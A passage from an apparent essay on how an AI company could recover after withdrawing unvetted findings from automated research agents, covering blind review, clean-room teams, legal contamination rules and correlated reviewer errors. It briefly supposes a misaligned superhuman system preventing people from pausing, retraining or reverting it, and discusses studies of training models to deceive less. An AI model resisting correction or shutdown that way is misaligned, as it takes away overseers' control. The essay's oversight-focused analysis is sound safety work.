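Some results can be checked without restoring anyone's judgement. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a central open problem in quantum computing theory. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof during the third day of the run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it.

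The conjecture is about polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a variable is the squared change in the polynomial's value when that variable flips, averaged over all inputs. By the theorem, however many variables there are, at least one has an influence no smaller than a fixed power of *v*/*d*, where *v* is the polynomial's variance and *d* its degree.

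The probability that a quantum computer answers "yes" is a polynomial of this kind in the bits of its input. An ordinary computer can therefore simulate it by reading one influential bit after another until the remaining bits hardly matter. So a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the input than an ordinary computer needs.

If PSI lost all confidence in its system, the theorem would still stand. Anyone could rerun the Lean check, and the result would not depend on what they already believed. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, accepts the proof, though he does not yet understand it, because it has a Lean certificate and human experts have gone through it (Aaronson, 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*).

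People still have to confirm that the formal statement Lean checked is the one mathematicians care about, and work out what it means. A misinterpretation appeared almost immediately, when one computer scientist told 137,000 followers on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". According to Aaronson, the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured didn't exist. It has no effect on Shor's algorithm, the quantum method for factoring large numbers. Someone who accepted the wrong interpretation could keep believing it indefinitely, and rerunning Lean would not correct it.

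*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that only some of the 372 mathematical results OpenAI released in October 2026 came with a certificate. At the time, people appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs. After a rollback, a company could keep the certified results but would need people to read the proofs of the others.

In an essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods. He thinks much of the field is like this, and that people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. He is more worried about "conceptual" research, where experiments and formal methods don't help much and people mainly have to evaluate ideas by thinking about them. He calls this a "comparatively underpowered" way to evaluate anything. Residual belief weakens it further, because the people doing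 the thinking are the ones whose beliefs have changed.

A benchmark score falls between a proof and a matter of judgement. A team can rerun the benchmark on a clean copy of the model and get a reliable number. But people still have to judge whether that number shows that the model will behave honestly after release, and they may judge it the way the agents taught them to.

It therefore makes sense to redo the checkable work first, so that researchers learn whether a method fails a clean rerun before they have to make subtle judgements about it. Carlsmith makes the related suggestion that automated experimental research could help test and improve how people evaluate everything else.

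### How other sciences recover

Scientists have abandoned many ideas that they once all believed, without being replaced by people who had never heard of those ideas. Physicists gave up the luminiferous aether. The psychologists who tested ego depletion had presumably read the papers that supported it. If people who were exposed to a false idea can correct a whole field, a company's researchers should be able to recover from a few months of bad results.

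Strong evidence can overturn even very confident beliefs. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that over several decades he often heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2, which would mean that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes little more than *n*² steps. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4. The experts' expectations did not make the proof harder to check.

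These examples suggest that researchers can recover from false findings when a proof or a clear experiment can settle the question. Recovery is less reliable where the evidence is weaker. Chauhan cites a project in which only about 36% of 100 published psychology studies replicated, and another that reproduced 11 of 53 landmark studies in cancer research. Researchers had already been building on those findings, and retracted papers are often still cited favourably.

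Recovery also takes time. Chauhan notes that failed replications, disagreements between colleagues and retractions correct a field over months or decades, whereas an AI system can generate and evaluate thousands of hypotheses before any of this happens. In alignment research, a company may not be able to wait that long, because it could discover its error only after it has released a dangerous model.

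The history of science therefore suggests that exposed researchers can recover when they get clear evidence in time. It doesn't show that they will recover before the next release decision, or on questions where the evidence is always ambiguous.

### When contamination defeats a rollback

A rollback achieves least when the decision depends mainly on judgement, everyone qualified to make it has seen the findings, and no decisive test is possible before the deadline. The manager in the worked example faced all three conditions. Her estimate was 78% after a rollback that should have taken it to 50%. The company had deleted every file, but it would probably make the same decision as before.

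The prospects for a rollback improve if any one of these conditions is missing. Nobody has to judge whether a certified proof is correct. A qualified person who has not seen the findings can give an opinion that doesn't depend on them. A decisive experiment can outweigh what the exposed researchers still believe. For example, a result that is 100 times as likely if the method fails as if it works would cut the manager's estimate that it works from 78% to about 3%.

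Even in the worst case, deletion keeps faulty data out of the next model's training and removes code that other teams might have copied. But a company may mistakenly treat the deletion as a complete reset and count its researchers' renewed agreement with the old conclusion as new evidence. If it knows the rollback is incomplete, it can at least demand stronger evidence before accepting that conclusion again.

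### The timing of a pause

A company that pauses earlier has fewer exposed people. Suppose three researchers read a set of results, and every exposed person tells one new colleague each week. Six people will know the results after one week, 24 after three and 96 after five. In a department of 200, a pause after three weeks leaves 176 people who have never heard of the findings, and a pause after five leaves 104. In practice, the spread slows as fewer unexposed colleagues remain, and people who hear a result secondhand may believe it less firmly. But unexposed experts are hard to replace, and a company may need them to review the new work.

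An early pause also leaves fewer decisions to reopen. A team that has known about a result for a week may only have changed its opinion, but after six months it may have hired people, cancelled projects and trained a new model because of that result. Researchers are also more likely to remember what they thought a week ago than half a year ago, so they can more easily return to their earlier estimates.

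Delay also changes what people read. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that 10,000 AI agents could produce about a trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, roughly 10,000 times the 100 million or so words that 1,000 people could read in a day of full-time reading. People would have to rely on summaries, and as the number of agents grew, each summary would have to cover more unchecked work. A researcher who reads for an hour a day could therefore absorb the conclusions of far more unvetted experiments in the second year than in the first.

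*AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI development has hidden influences on people's ideas, that social dynamics can amplify these influences, and that early interventions may reverse the dangerous results. This supports the general case for acting early, but it is a position paper about society as a whole and does not measure how quickly a research team becomes harder to correct.

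Other reasons to slow down have nothing to do with researchers' memories. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world would be ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Researchers' memories would be a minor problem if a strongly superhuman, misaligned system prevented people from pausing it, retraining it or reverting to an earlier model, as Lermen warns it might.

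The first signs of trouble are often false alarms, so a company that pauses work at each one will lose a lot of sound research. A less disruptive response is to let the agents continue but stop circulating their results while someone investigates. The company can later delete any files the agents produce in the meantime. People would have to steer the agents less closely to avoid seeing the results, so this suits a short investigation better than a long one.

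## Does keeping reviewers blind to unvetted results help?

A blind reviewer is one who must record a judgement before seeing certain results. She has to learn something about a finding to assess it, so she is never completely blind, but a company can choose what she sees and in what order.

A company could hide several things from the person who reviews one of the 400 results about the training method that might reduce deception.

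| What the company hides | What the reviewer still sees | What this protects |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion | The question, method and data | Her view of the method, which might otherwise depend on whether she likes the answer |
| The agents' other results | This result in full | Her view of this result, which might otherwise depend on the other 399 |
| The fact that an AI did the work | The whole report | The work itself, which she might otherwise trust too much or too little |

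Hiding the AI's role is probably a mistake. In breast cancer screening, two radiologists often read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) sometimes replaced the first reader with an AI. Four radiologists reviewed the first reader's marks on mammograms from 220 women. When they knew whether the marks came from an AI or a colleague, they corrected an error in 19.1% of cases, compared with 13.6% when they did not know. Their odds of overturning a mistake were also about twice as high if the AI had made it.

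Most of the AI mistakes the radiologists corrected were false alarms, and in 13 cases they dismissed a cancer that the AI had marked correctly. Still, they seem to have used the information well. Gallegos and colleagues found that an AI label did not make political messages less persuasive, but these radiologists had also read a summary of the AI's common failures. Knowing how an agent tends to go wrong helps a reviewer decide where to look for errors.

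### Hidden answers in physics

In blind analysis, researchers hide part of the data or the result from themselves until they have finished the analysis. Klein and Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* gives an early example from 1932, when the physicist Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The final calculation required the exact angle between his electron source and his detector. He asked his machinist to make it close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees, and did the rest of the work without knowing the true figure.

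The most common bias that blinding is meant to prevent arises when physicists look for mistakes until they get the number they expected, then publish it. Small choices about the data can also add up. In one of Klein and Roodman's examples, an analysis starts with 2,500 events and applies ten selection rules, each of which should keep 90% of them. That should leave about 872 events, give or take about 30 (the square root of 872) from random variation. If the physicist can see which settings favour a discovery, and each rule ends up keeping 1% more events than it should, about 963 are left. The extra 91 look like a signal three times as large as the random variation, although there is no real signal. Klein and Roodman add that a bias of 1% per rule would take some effort to produce.

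The Muon g-2 collaboration at Fermilab, a US physics laboratory, hid its result by changing the speed of a clock. Its experiment measures the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. An earlier measurement had differed from the theoretical prediction by about 3.5 standard deviations, so physicists had reason to hope for a particular answer. The result depends on how fast the muons' spins rotate in a magnetic field, and the detectors that record this rotation are timed by a clock with a nominal frequency of 40 MHz. According to APS Physics, two people from outside the collaboration applied a secret offset to the clock.

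Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026), in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, report that the hidden frequency was between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz, which is 25 to 75 parts per million too low. Every rotation frequency the analysts calculated was therefore too high by an unknown amount in that range. The range was about 400 times wider than the final uncertainty of 0.127 parts per million, so the analysts could check their work without knowing whether the result was one they would like.

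Five teams analysed the data, and each also had its own secret offset. *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) explains that, for the first data, each group chose a phrase, which a program converted into a hidden number that shifted the group's result by up to about 24 parts per million in either direction. Khechadoorian explains in *Double Blinding Procedure for Muon g-2* that this was to stop the groups from influencing one another. The groups switched to a common offset and compared results only after each had finished and others had reviewed its work. The secret clock frequency was revealed last. According to *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022), the collaboration had to agree unanimously first.

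The experiment's three sets of results, published between 2021 and 2025, agreed with one another and with the earlier measurement. The agreement is reassuring, but nobody ran the same analysis without blinding, so it's hard to say how much blinding contributed.

It is also unclear how much bias there was to prevent. Klein and Roodman compared about 80 historical measurements with the published average at the time and with the modern value. The measurements were closer to the old averages, scoring 131 against them and 250 against the modern values on a standard measure of disagreement, where unbiased results should score about 80. Physicists who steered towards the accepted answer would produce this pattern, but Klein and Roodman acknowledge that physicists who all used the same flawed technique would too. Golub (2023) argues in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* that the second explanation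 is more likely, since the big shifts in measured values came when accuracy improved sharply, and that blinding is overkill for a problem that may not exist.

The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for wider use of blind analysis in a 2015 Nature essay, according to Stanford News (2015). AI research could easily adopt it where the result is a number. For example, a company could add a secret offset to every benchmark score, and its researchers could still debug the code, compare settings and decide which runs to exclude.

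Blinding is harder when a reviewer reads a model's conversations one by one to see whether it lied. Klein and Roodman warn that none of their methods works when people inspect events individually. Here it would make more sense to borrow from medical trials. The company could mix conversations from the trained and untrained models and hide which model wrote each one until the reviewer has classified them all.

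### Fingerprints and the order of evidence

The best-known evidence that a suggested answer can sway experts comes from fingerprint examiners. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. A colleague falsely told the examiner that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, then asked the examiner to ignore this and judge only the prints.

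Only one of the five examiners still called the prints a match. Three said the prints did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide. Five is a tiny sample, and examiners sometimes contradict their earlier decisions even without a misleading story. But four changes out of five is a lot, and all the examiners had been told to disregard the story.

Dror and other researchers proposed linear sequential unmasking in 2015 as a response to this problem. The examiner first studies the mark from the crime scene alone, and records its features and how confident she is in them. Only then does she see the suspect's print. The order matters because after seeing a suspect's clear print, she would know what to look for in a smudged mark. She may revise her first analysis, within limits, but the original stays on file and she has to document the change. The evidence for the procedure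 comes mainly from experiments that demonstrate the bias, and much less from error rates in laboratories that have adopted it.

In the deception study, the model's conversations are like the crime-scene mark, and the agents' conclusion is like the suspect's print. A reviewer who reads the conversations first can write down how often the model seems to mislead people. If she has already read that deception fell by 80%, she may see an ambiguous reply as honest.

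### Reviewing a study without its results

An experiment at two orthopaedic journals gives more direct evidence that a study's conclusion affects how reviewers judge its method. In *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review*, Emerson and colleagues (2010) sent each reviewer one of two versions of an invented study. Both versions had identical methods and the same planted errors, but the treatment made a difference in only one of them.

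About 97% of reviewers recommended publishing the positive version, compared with 80% for the other. They also scored the identical methods section higher when the result was positive (8.2 against 7.5 out of 10) and found about half as many of the planted errors (0.41 against 0.85 on average). A reviewer who knows that an agent's experiment succeeded may be less likely to notice its flaws.

Some journals now accept or reject studies, called Registered Reports, before anyone has collected the data. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of ordinary psychology papers but in only 44% of Registered Reports. The gap can't all be due to reviewers, because the format also stops authors from adjusting their analysis or leaving a failed study unpublished, and authors may choose it for riskier ideas. But it does suggest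 that a literature looks very different when nobody can select studies by their results.

An automated research programme could do something similar with little extra work. Chen and colleagues' agents already write their mini-papers before they run any tests, so a company could give reviewers the mini-papers and withhold the scores. It would also have to remove any references to earlier leaderboard scores from the mini-papers.

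### Judging before and after the AI

Seeing an AI's answer before making a judgment can greatly reduce accuracy when the answer is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

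In their third 2023 experiment, Vicente and Matute tested whether people would resist bad advice if they had already learned to do the task alone. The 197 participants classified two sets of 40 tissue samples. Half had the biased AI's labels for the first set, and the other half had them for the second. The table shows how often they misclassified the samples that the AI always got wrong.

| | First 40 samples | Next 40 samples |
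|---|---|---|
| AI first, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Alone first, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had just classified 93% of these samples correctly on their own made about five times as many errors once they were shown the AI's labels. About 81% of all participants noticed that the AI made mistakes. Practice evidently didn't protect them, but the experiment didn't require anyone to commit to an answer on a sample before seeing the AI's label for it.

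Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with AI advice in *Who Goes First?*. Those required to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Committing first therefore seems to make people more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad.

If the AI is good, forming a judgement before seeing its opinion can even be a disadvantage. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 doctors diagnosed written cases. They scored 85% when they could consult the AI from the start, 82% when they answered first and revised after seeing its opinion, and 75% without it. The difference between the two orders was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9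 percentage points higher. The AI alone scored 87%, so following it was usually wise. The trial therefore can't show which order is safer with an AI whose reliability is in doubt.

Transcripts from the trial suggested that the doctor's answer also influenced the AI, even though the AI had instructions to analyse each case before considering that answer. A company that uses a second AI to check its reviewers should therefore not show that AI the reviewers' notes.

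Requiring reviewers to correct the errors they find also affects their judgments. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Half only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to supply the right one. The group that had to supply corrections let more errors through but rejected fewer correct figures, and its overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct them, so that finding a mistake doesn't create extra work for the person who finds it.

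People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors in this experiment than people who liked it. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers probably hold more favourable views of AI than most people. If so, they may miss more errors when they review the agents' work. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference.

### A blind review of the 400 results

These practices suggest a procedure for the deception study, assuming the agents have finished their work but the reviewers have not yet read it.

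1. Before seeing anything from the agents, each reviewer writes down what she would count as deception, how she would test for it and how likely she thinks the method is to work.
2. A coordinator, who will not review anything or decide what to do about the method, removes the scores, charts and conclusions from the reports. She gives each report a random number and puts them in random order.
3. The reviewer reads the question, method and code of one report. She notes any flaws, and estimates how likely the experiment would be to succeed if the method works and if it doesn't.
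4. She does this for her whole batch before she learns any of the results.
5. The coordinator reveals the results. The reviewer records a new verdict next to the old one, and explains any change.
6. Someone else repairs or reruns the flawed experiments.

The reviewer can use the estimates from step 3 to calculate how much the result should change her mind. Suppose she gives the method a 30% chance of working. She thinks the experiment would succeed 80% of the time if the method works, and 40% of the time if it doesn't, because the test is lenient. A success is then twice as likely if the method works, so it should double her odds from 3:7 to 6:7, or 46%. A failure should lower her estimate to 12.5%. If she learns that the experiment succeeded and now feels 70% sure, she has to say what else persuaded her.

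The same record would help if the company withdrew the result. Unlike the researcher who stopped at 55%, this reviewer could look up her original estimate, though she may still find it hard to feel only 30% confident.

The coordinator could also test the reviewers by including some reports with planted errors. If the reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, they are probably missing a large share of the real errors of the same kind. Klein and Roodman describe a similar technique in physics, in which experimenters add an unknown number of false events to the data to hide the true count.

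Reviewing all 400 results this way would take 600 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work for one person, if the coordinator needs 15 minutes to prepare each report and one reviewer needs an hour to judge it and another 15 minutes after the reveal. Five reviewers would each spend about two weeks judging 80 reports before seeing any results. This estimate leaves out the planted errors and all repairs, and an hour is not long to understand unfamiliar code. Chen and colleagues' five agents made roughly 150 attempts in a 48-hour run, so at that rate they could produce the next 400 in less than a week.

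A company would probably have to review a sample. Reviewing 40 reports chosen at random would take 60 hours. If reviewers found no serious flaws in those reports, the company could be 95% confident that they would find such flaws in no more than about 7% of the full set. It should also review every result that an important decision depends on.

### Where blind review breaks down

The question may already contain the agents' framing. If the agents treated only lies as deception, a reviewer may find nothing wrong with a method that counts lies accurately. If she writes her own definition first, she may notice what theirs leaves out, unless she has worked with theirs for so long that she writes that one down. Conceptual mistakes like this are also hard to notice. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught 82% of the figures with a simple copying error, but only 31% of those that were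 wrong for a conceptual reason. Blinding does not give reviewers the understanding they need to catch such mistakes. Klein and Roodman make the same point about physics, where blinding removes the experimenter's bias but does not fix any other flaw in the approach.

Hidden results also tend to leak. If agents write up mostly successes, a reviewer can guess the conclusion of any report without opening it. A sentence such as "we then tried the method on a larger model" implies that it worked on the smaller one. The software can also reveal the result. In a German screening programme, radiologists could see in their list of cases whether the AI had classified each mammogram as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that some radiologists read all the "normal" cases in the AI-supported viewer and then switched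 to other software for the rest.

Reviewers can also infer a hidden result from related ones. *Blinding multi-probe cosmological experiments* (2019) notes that when several measurements bear on the same quantity, altering one of them can produce data that experts immediately recognise as impossible. Similarly, a reviewer who sees the scores of three similar experiments can estimate the hidden fourth. Results can also leak through conversation. A survey of distant galaxies, described in *Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Results* (2023), gave each analysis team differently altered data so that they couldn't discover the true values by comparing notes. That works for numbers, but a company can't easily alter the gist of a result that many colleagues have already discussed.

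Blinding can also hide information that a reviewer needs. A score of 99% on a difficult test would make most researchers suspect that the test questions had got into the training data, but a reviewer who can't see the score has no reason to check. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist whose team was looking for a rare particle decay. Because an earlier experiment had suggested an extremely low upper limit on the signal, the team concentrated on removing background noise. The signal turned out to be about a hundred times larger than that limit, and they "could have seen it" on the first day if they had looked at the right data. Golub describes an experiment that hid both the sign and the size of its result, and had to reveal the sign early because the physicists could not assess their errors properly without it.

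This is why the procedure has a second verdict after the reveal, and why it should hide only as much information as is needed to prevent bias, which *Measurement of Ω_m, Ω_Λ from a blind analysis of Type Ia supernovae* also recommends. Someone also has to look at all the experiments together, because a reviewer who sees them one at a time can't tell whether they share a false assumption. The coordinator is in the best position to notice this, but she has seen all the results.

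Finally, recording a judgement before seeing the result keeps that judgement independent, but not later ones. The people in Glickman and Sharot's experiments absorbed the AI's bias even though they always answered first. If the coordinator revealed each result as soon as the reviewer had judged the method, the second judgement would be less independent than the first, and the eightieth much less so. Revealing the results only at the end of the batch solves this for all 80 reports, but the reviewer then knows 80 results and can no longer review the subject blind. If the agents produce 400 related results a month and each month's results need five new reviewers, a company with 30 qualified people will run out in six months.

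## Do separate teams help?

A company that relies on blind reviewers will run out of them unless it keeps some people away from the findings. A separate team has had no contact with a set of findings, so it can judge or redo the work independently. Lawyers and engineers have used such teams for decades because people, including judges, are bad at disregarding what they have read.

Most of these arrangements exist to show that nobody used forbidden information. A company that has withdrawn its agents' results needs to show this too. It also needs a separate team that makes different mistakes from the agents and from the researchers who believed them, which is harder to arrange.

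### Clean rooms

In the 1980s, Phoenix Technologies wanted to sell a BIOS (the built-in software that starts a personal computer) that worked like IBM's without copying it. One group studied IBM's BIOS and wrote a specification of what it did. Programmers who had not seen IBM's code then wrote a new BIOS from the specification alone.

Companies now use this "clean room" method mainly to protect themselves against claims that they stole trade secrets. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025), written by a group of American lawyers, describes several versions. A strict one works as follows:

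1. The company lists the information that must stay out and chooses a "clean team" that has never had access to it, sometimes after asking candidates about their previous jobs.
2. A "dirty team", which may study the existing product, writes a specification of what the new one must do.
3. A monitor checks the specification for protected information and returns it to the dirty team until there is none left.
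4. The clean team builds the product. Any questions for the dirty team, and the answers, go through the monitor.
5. The monitor checks the finished product.

Clean rooms can become contaminated. In a 2014 case that the Commentary cites, UPI Semiconductor had hired outside firms to draw new chip layouts, but this did not count as a clean room because there was evidence of contamination. The monitor is also hard to choose, because someone from outside the company is more independent but may not recognise what has to stay out. A research company would have the same difficulty, since only someone who knows the agents' ideas well can notice them in a specification.

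The Commentary accepts that a company sometimes can't do without an exposed employee, and suggests limiting her to high-level guidance or to approving the final product. That may be reasonable when the aim is to avoid copying code, but in research the same arrangement would let an exposed person make the decision that most needs protecting from contamination.

A clean room can also show what people would have produced without exposure. In the 1980s Intel accused the Japanese company NEC of copying its microcode, the tiny instructions that help run a microprocessor. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that Intel pointed to similar errors in the two versions, while NEC said the hardware forced the similarities. An engineer who had no access to either version then wrote new microcode for the same hardware. According to Tech Monitor, NEC considered the result very similar to Intel's, but Intel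 saw significant differences.

In February 1989 Judge William Gray ruled that NEC's microcode did not infringe Intel's copyright (Brock 1989, *Current Cases*). Intel had in any case forfeited the copyright, because many chips were shipped without a copyright notice (Los Angeles Times, *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory*).

A company could use a separate team for the same kind of comparison. Suppose that after withdrawing the 400 results on deception, its researchers decide to test the agents' training method first. The agents' results may have influenced that choice, but if an unexposed team with the same problem also picks that method, it may be the obvious one to try. If the unexposed team picks something else, the company should ask what persuaded its own researchers. One team's choice is weak evidence either way, but it is better evidence than the researchers' own account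 of whether the agents influenced them.

### Compelled testimony

American courts often have to decide whether someone has used information they should not have used. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government can't force people to testify against themselves in a criminal case unless it grants them immunity. The Supreme Court held in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) that prosecutors may not then use the testimony, anything derived from it, or any lead it gave them. They can still prosecute the witness, but they must prove that all their evidence came from a source "wholly independent" of the testimony.

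By this standard, a company would have to show both that its new experiments contain no withdrawn data and that the withdrawn results did not suggest which experiments to run.

Courts have been more lenient about what prosecutors think than about what witnesses say. *United States v. Allen* (2017), a ruling by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, describes the main precedents. *United States v. McDaniel* (1973), from another appeals court, can be read to bar the government from prosecuting someone if his testimony might have had even a tangential influence on the prosecutor's thinking. The Second Circuit declined to follow that reasoning in 1988, but it has also held that a prosecutor can't meet the *Kastigar* standard just by saying she didn't use the testimony.

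The leading case on witnesses is the 1990 appeal of Oliver North, a White House aide involved in the Iran-Contra affair. The court held that witnesses may not use a defendant's compelled testimony to refresh their memories, focus their thoughts, organise what they say or change their statements.

*Allen* shows how hard it is to prove that none of this has happened. A jury convicted Anthony Allen and Anthony Conti, former employees of the Dutch bank Rabobank, of fraud for helping to manipulate LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Analyzes Second Circuit Reversal of Rabobank Libor Convictions* (2017), a British regulator had earlier compelled both men to testify under threat of prison, which British law allows. The regulator then began a case against their colleague Paul Robson and, following its normal procedure, gave him their testimony, which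 he read closely, taking several pages of notes. When the regulator dropped his case, American prosecutors took it up, and Robson pleaded guilty and became an important witness against Allen and Conti.

Robson said that Allen's testimony had not influenced him. But by the government's own count, 27 of the 58 topics he discussed at the trial had also come up in that testimony. Before he read it, he had told the regulator a very different story. For example, he told the jury about an altercation between two colleagues that he had not mentioned to the regulator, and it was unclear whether he had seen it or only read about it.

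The Second Circuit ruled that the government had to prove that reading the testimony "did not shape, alter, or affect" Robson's evidence. A general denial from a witness whose story had changed so much was not enough. The court overturned both convictions and dismissed the charges. According to The Insider's *Second Circuit Sends Shivers Down DOJ’s Spine* (2017), American prosecutors had done their best to keep the compelled statements out of their investigation, but the contamination reached them through a witness.

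The court said the most effective proof is a record of what a witness said before exposure, which lawyers call "canned" testimony. If the witness's later account matches the record, the exposure probably did not change it. An estimate that a researcher wrote down before reading the agents' results could serve the same purpose. The court did not decide whether prosecutors must also rule out influences that leave no trace, such as a subtle effect on how a witness organises his thoughts, though these may be the influences that matter most in research.

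A company could borrow the legal rule on burden of proof. After results are withdrawn, it could assume that an exposed researcher's support for the method comes from those results unless she can point to another source. But it shouldn't borrow the penalty, which exists to protect a defendant's rights. The company should still run a good experiment if an exposed researcher proposes it.

### Filter teams

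Investigators who seize a lawyer's computer may find confidential messages to clients, which the prosecutors on the case must not read. The government can give the files to a filter team of lawyers and agents who have no other role in the case. The team reads everything, passes on what the prosecutors may see and holds back the rest.

If the filter team sends the prosecutors a confidential letter by mistake, they can't undo having read it. The filter team also works for the same government as the prosecutors and may share their view of what counts as confidential.

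A company could have a filter team read its agents' reports and release each result only after someone has vetted it. This would keep unvetted findings away from other researchers as well as out of shared files. The filter team would quickly become the group most exposed to unvetted findings, so it shouldn't include anyone whose independent judgement the company will need later. Filtering would also slow research, and the company might be tempted to release results early.

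### Separate people, shared mistakes

Two groups that never communicate can still make the same mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from N-version programming, in which people separately write several versions of a program. A computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, a majority will rarely be wrong at once.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all the programs on a million simulated cases and compared the answers with those of another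 program that had already been through several million tests.

Individually, the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, about ten times the 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. When they do, the angle at one of the points is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle and zero if it is at the end. More than one student handled only one of these cases.

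Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson identified involved programs from both universities, so having the same teachers can't explain the pattern. They did not blame the specification either, since researchers had already corrected it in an earlier experiment. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. Testing may also remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones, much as Bowkis and colleagues expect human review to leave the errors that reviewers can't see.

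The programs were short and most of the students had little professional experience, but the student with the most experience in real-time systems also made several of the shared mistakes. Critics blamed how the students developed the programs. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that failures were also not independent in a NASA experiment with 20 programs. They add that more testing may not help, because people who write tests tend to overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

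Extra versions still reduced failures. A single program failed on about 700 cases in a million on average, while three programs that voted failed on about 40. Given the programs' individual failure rates, three would have failed on only about one case in a million if their failures had been independent.

The same reasoning applies to two teams that review research. Suppose each team misses a serious error with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is *r*. If *r* is 0, the misses are independent, and if it is 1, the teams always miss the same errors. The probability that both teams miss an error is

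*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

Here *p*² is the probability for independent teams, and *r* · *p*(1 − *p*) is the covariance, which measures how much more often their misses coincide. If each team misses 20% of errors, the results are as follows:

| Correlation between the teams' misses | Errors that both teams miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.75 | 16% |
| 1 | 20% |

Suppose 100 of the agents' 400 results contain a serious error, and one team would miss 20 of them. Adding a second team would reduce the number missed to four if the two teams' misses were independent. If the correlation between their misses were 0.5, the second team would have a 60% chance of missing each error the first team missed, so 12 would remain.

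When errors are rare, even a tiny correlation between programs' failures can make joint failures much more common. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average pair of programs failed together on about 13 cases in a million. If each program fails with probability 0.0007, a correlation of only 0.02 gives about 14 joint failures in a million, compared with 0.5 if the failures were independent. Independence is also hard to show for very reliable programs, because an experiment would produce too few joint failures to count. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that has to be extremely reliable.

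Research reviewers make far more mistakes than these programs, so a company could plant errors to estimate how correlated the reviewers' mistakes are. If two teams each miss 20 out of 100 planted errors, and both miss the same 12, the correlation is 0.5. But this estimate covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

### What separated teams still share

Someone has to tell a separate team what to work on, and those instructions can pass on the agents' ideas. Suppose the company asks an unexposed team to "test whether the training method reduces deception, meaning statements that the model internally represents as false". The team has never opened the agents' files, but it now has their preferred method and their definition of deception. A monitor would easily spot a copied score, but might not notice a copied definition if he already uses it himself.

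It would be better to describe the decision the company has to make: "We need to know whether this model will mislead users after release. Decide what counts as misleading, and how to reduce it." The team might then think about true statements that leave out something important. But two teams with such open instructions may answer different questions, so the company can't simply compare their scores.

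It also helps to have more than one person write the instructions. Knight and Leveson mention a project that wrote two independent specifications and checked them against each other before anyone wrote the programs. Another project used three specifications in different languages, but the same person wrote all of them, so the independence was "syntactic only". Similarly, an exposed manager who rewords the agents' question is still asking the same question.

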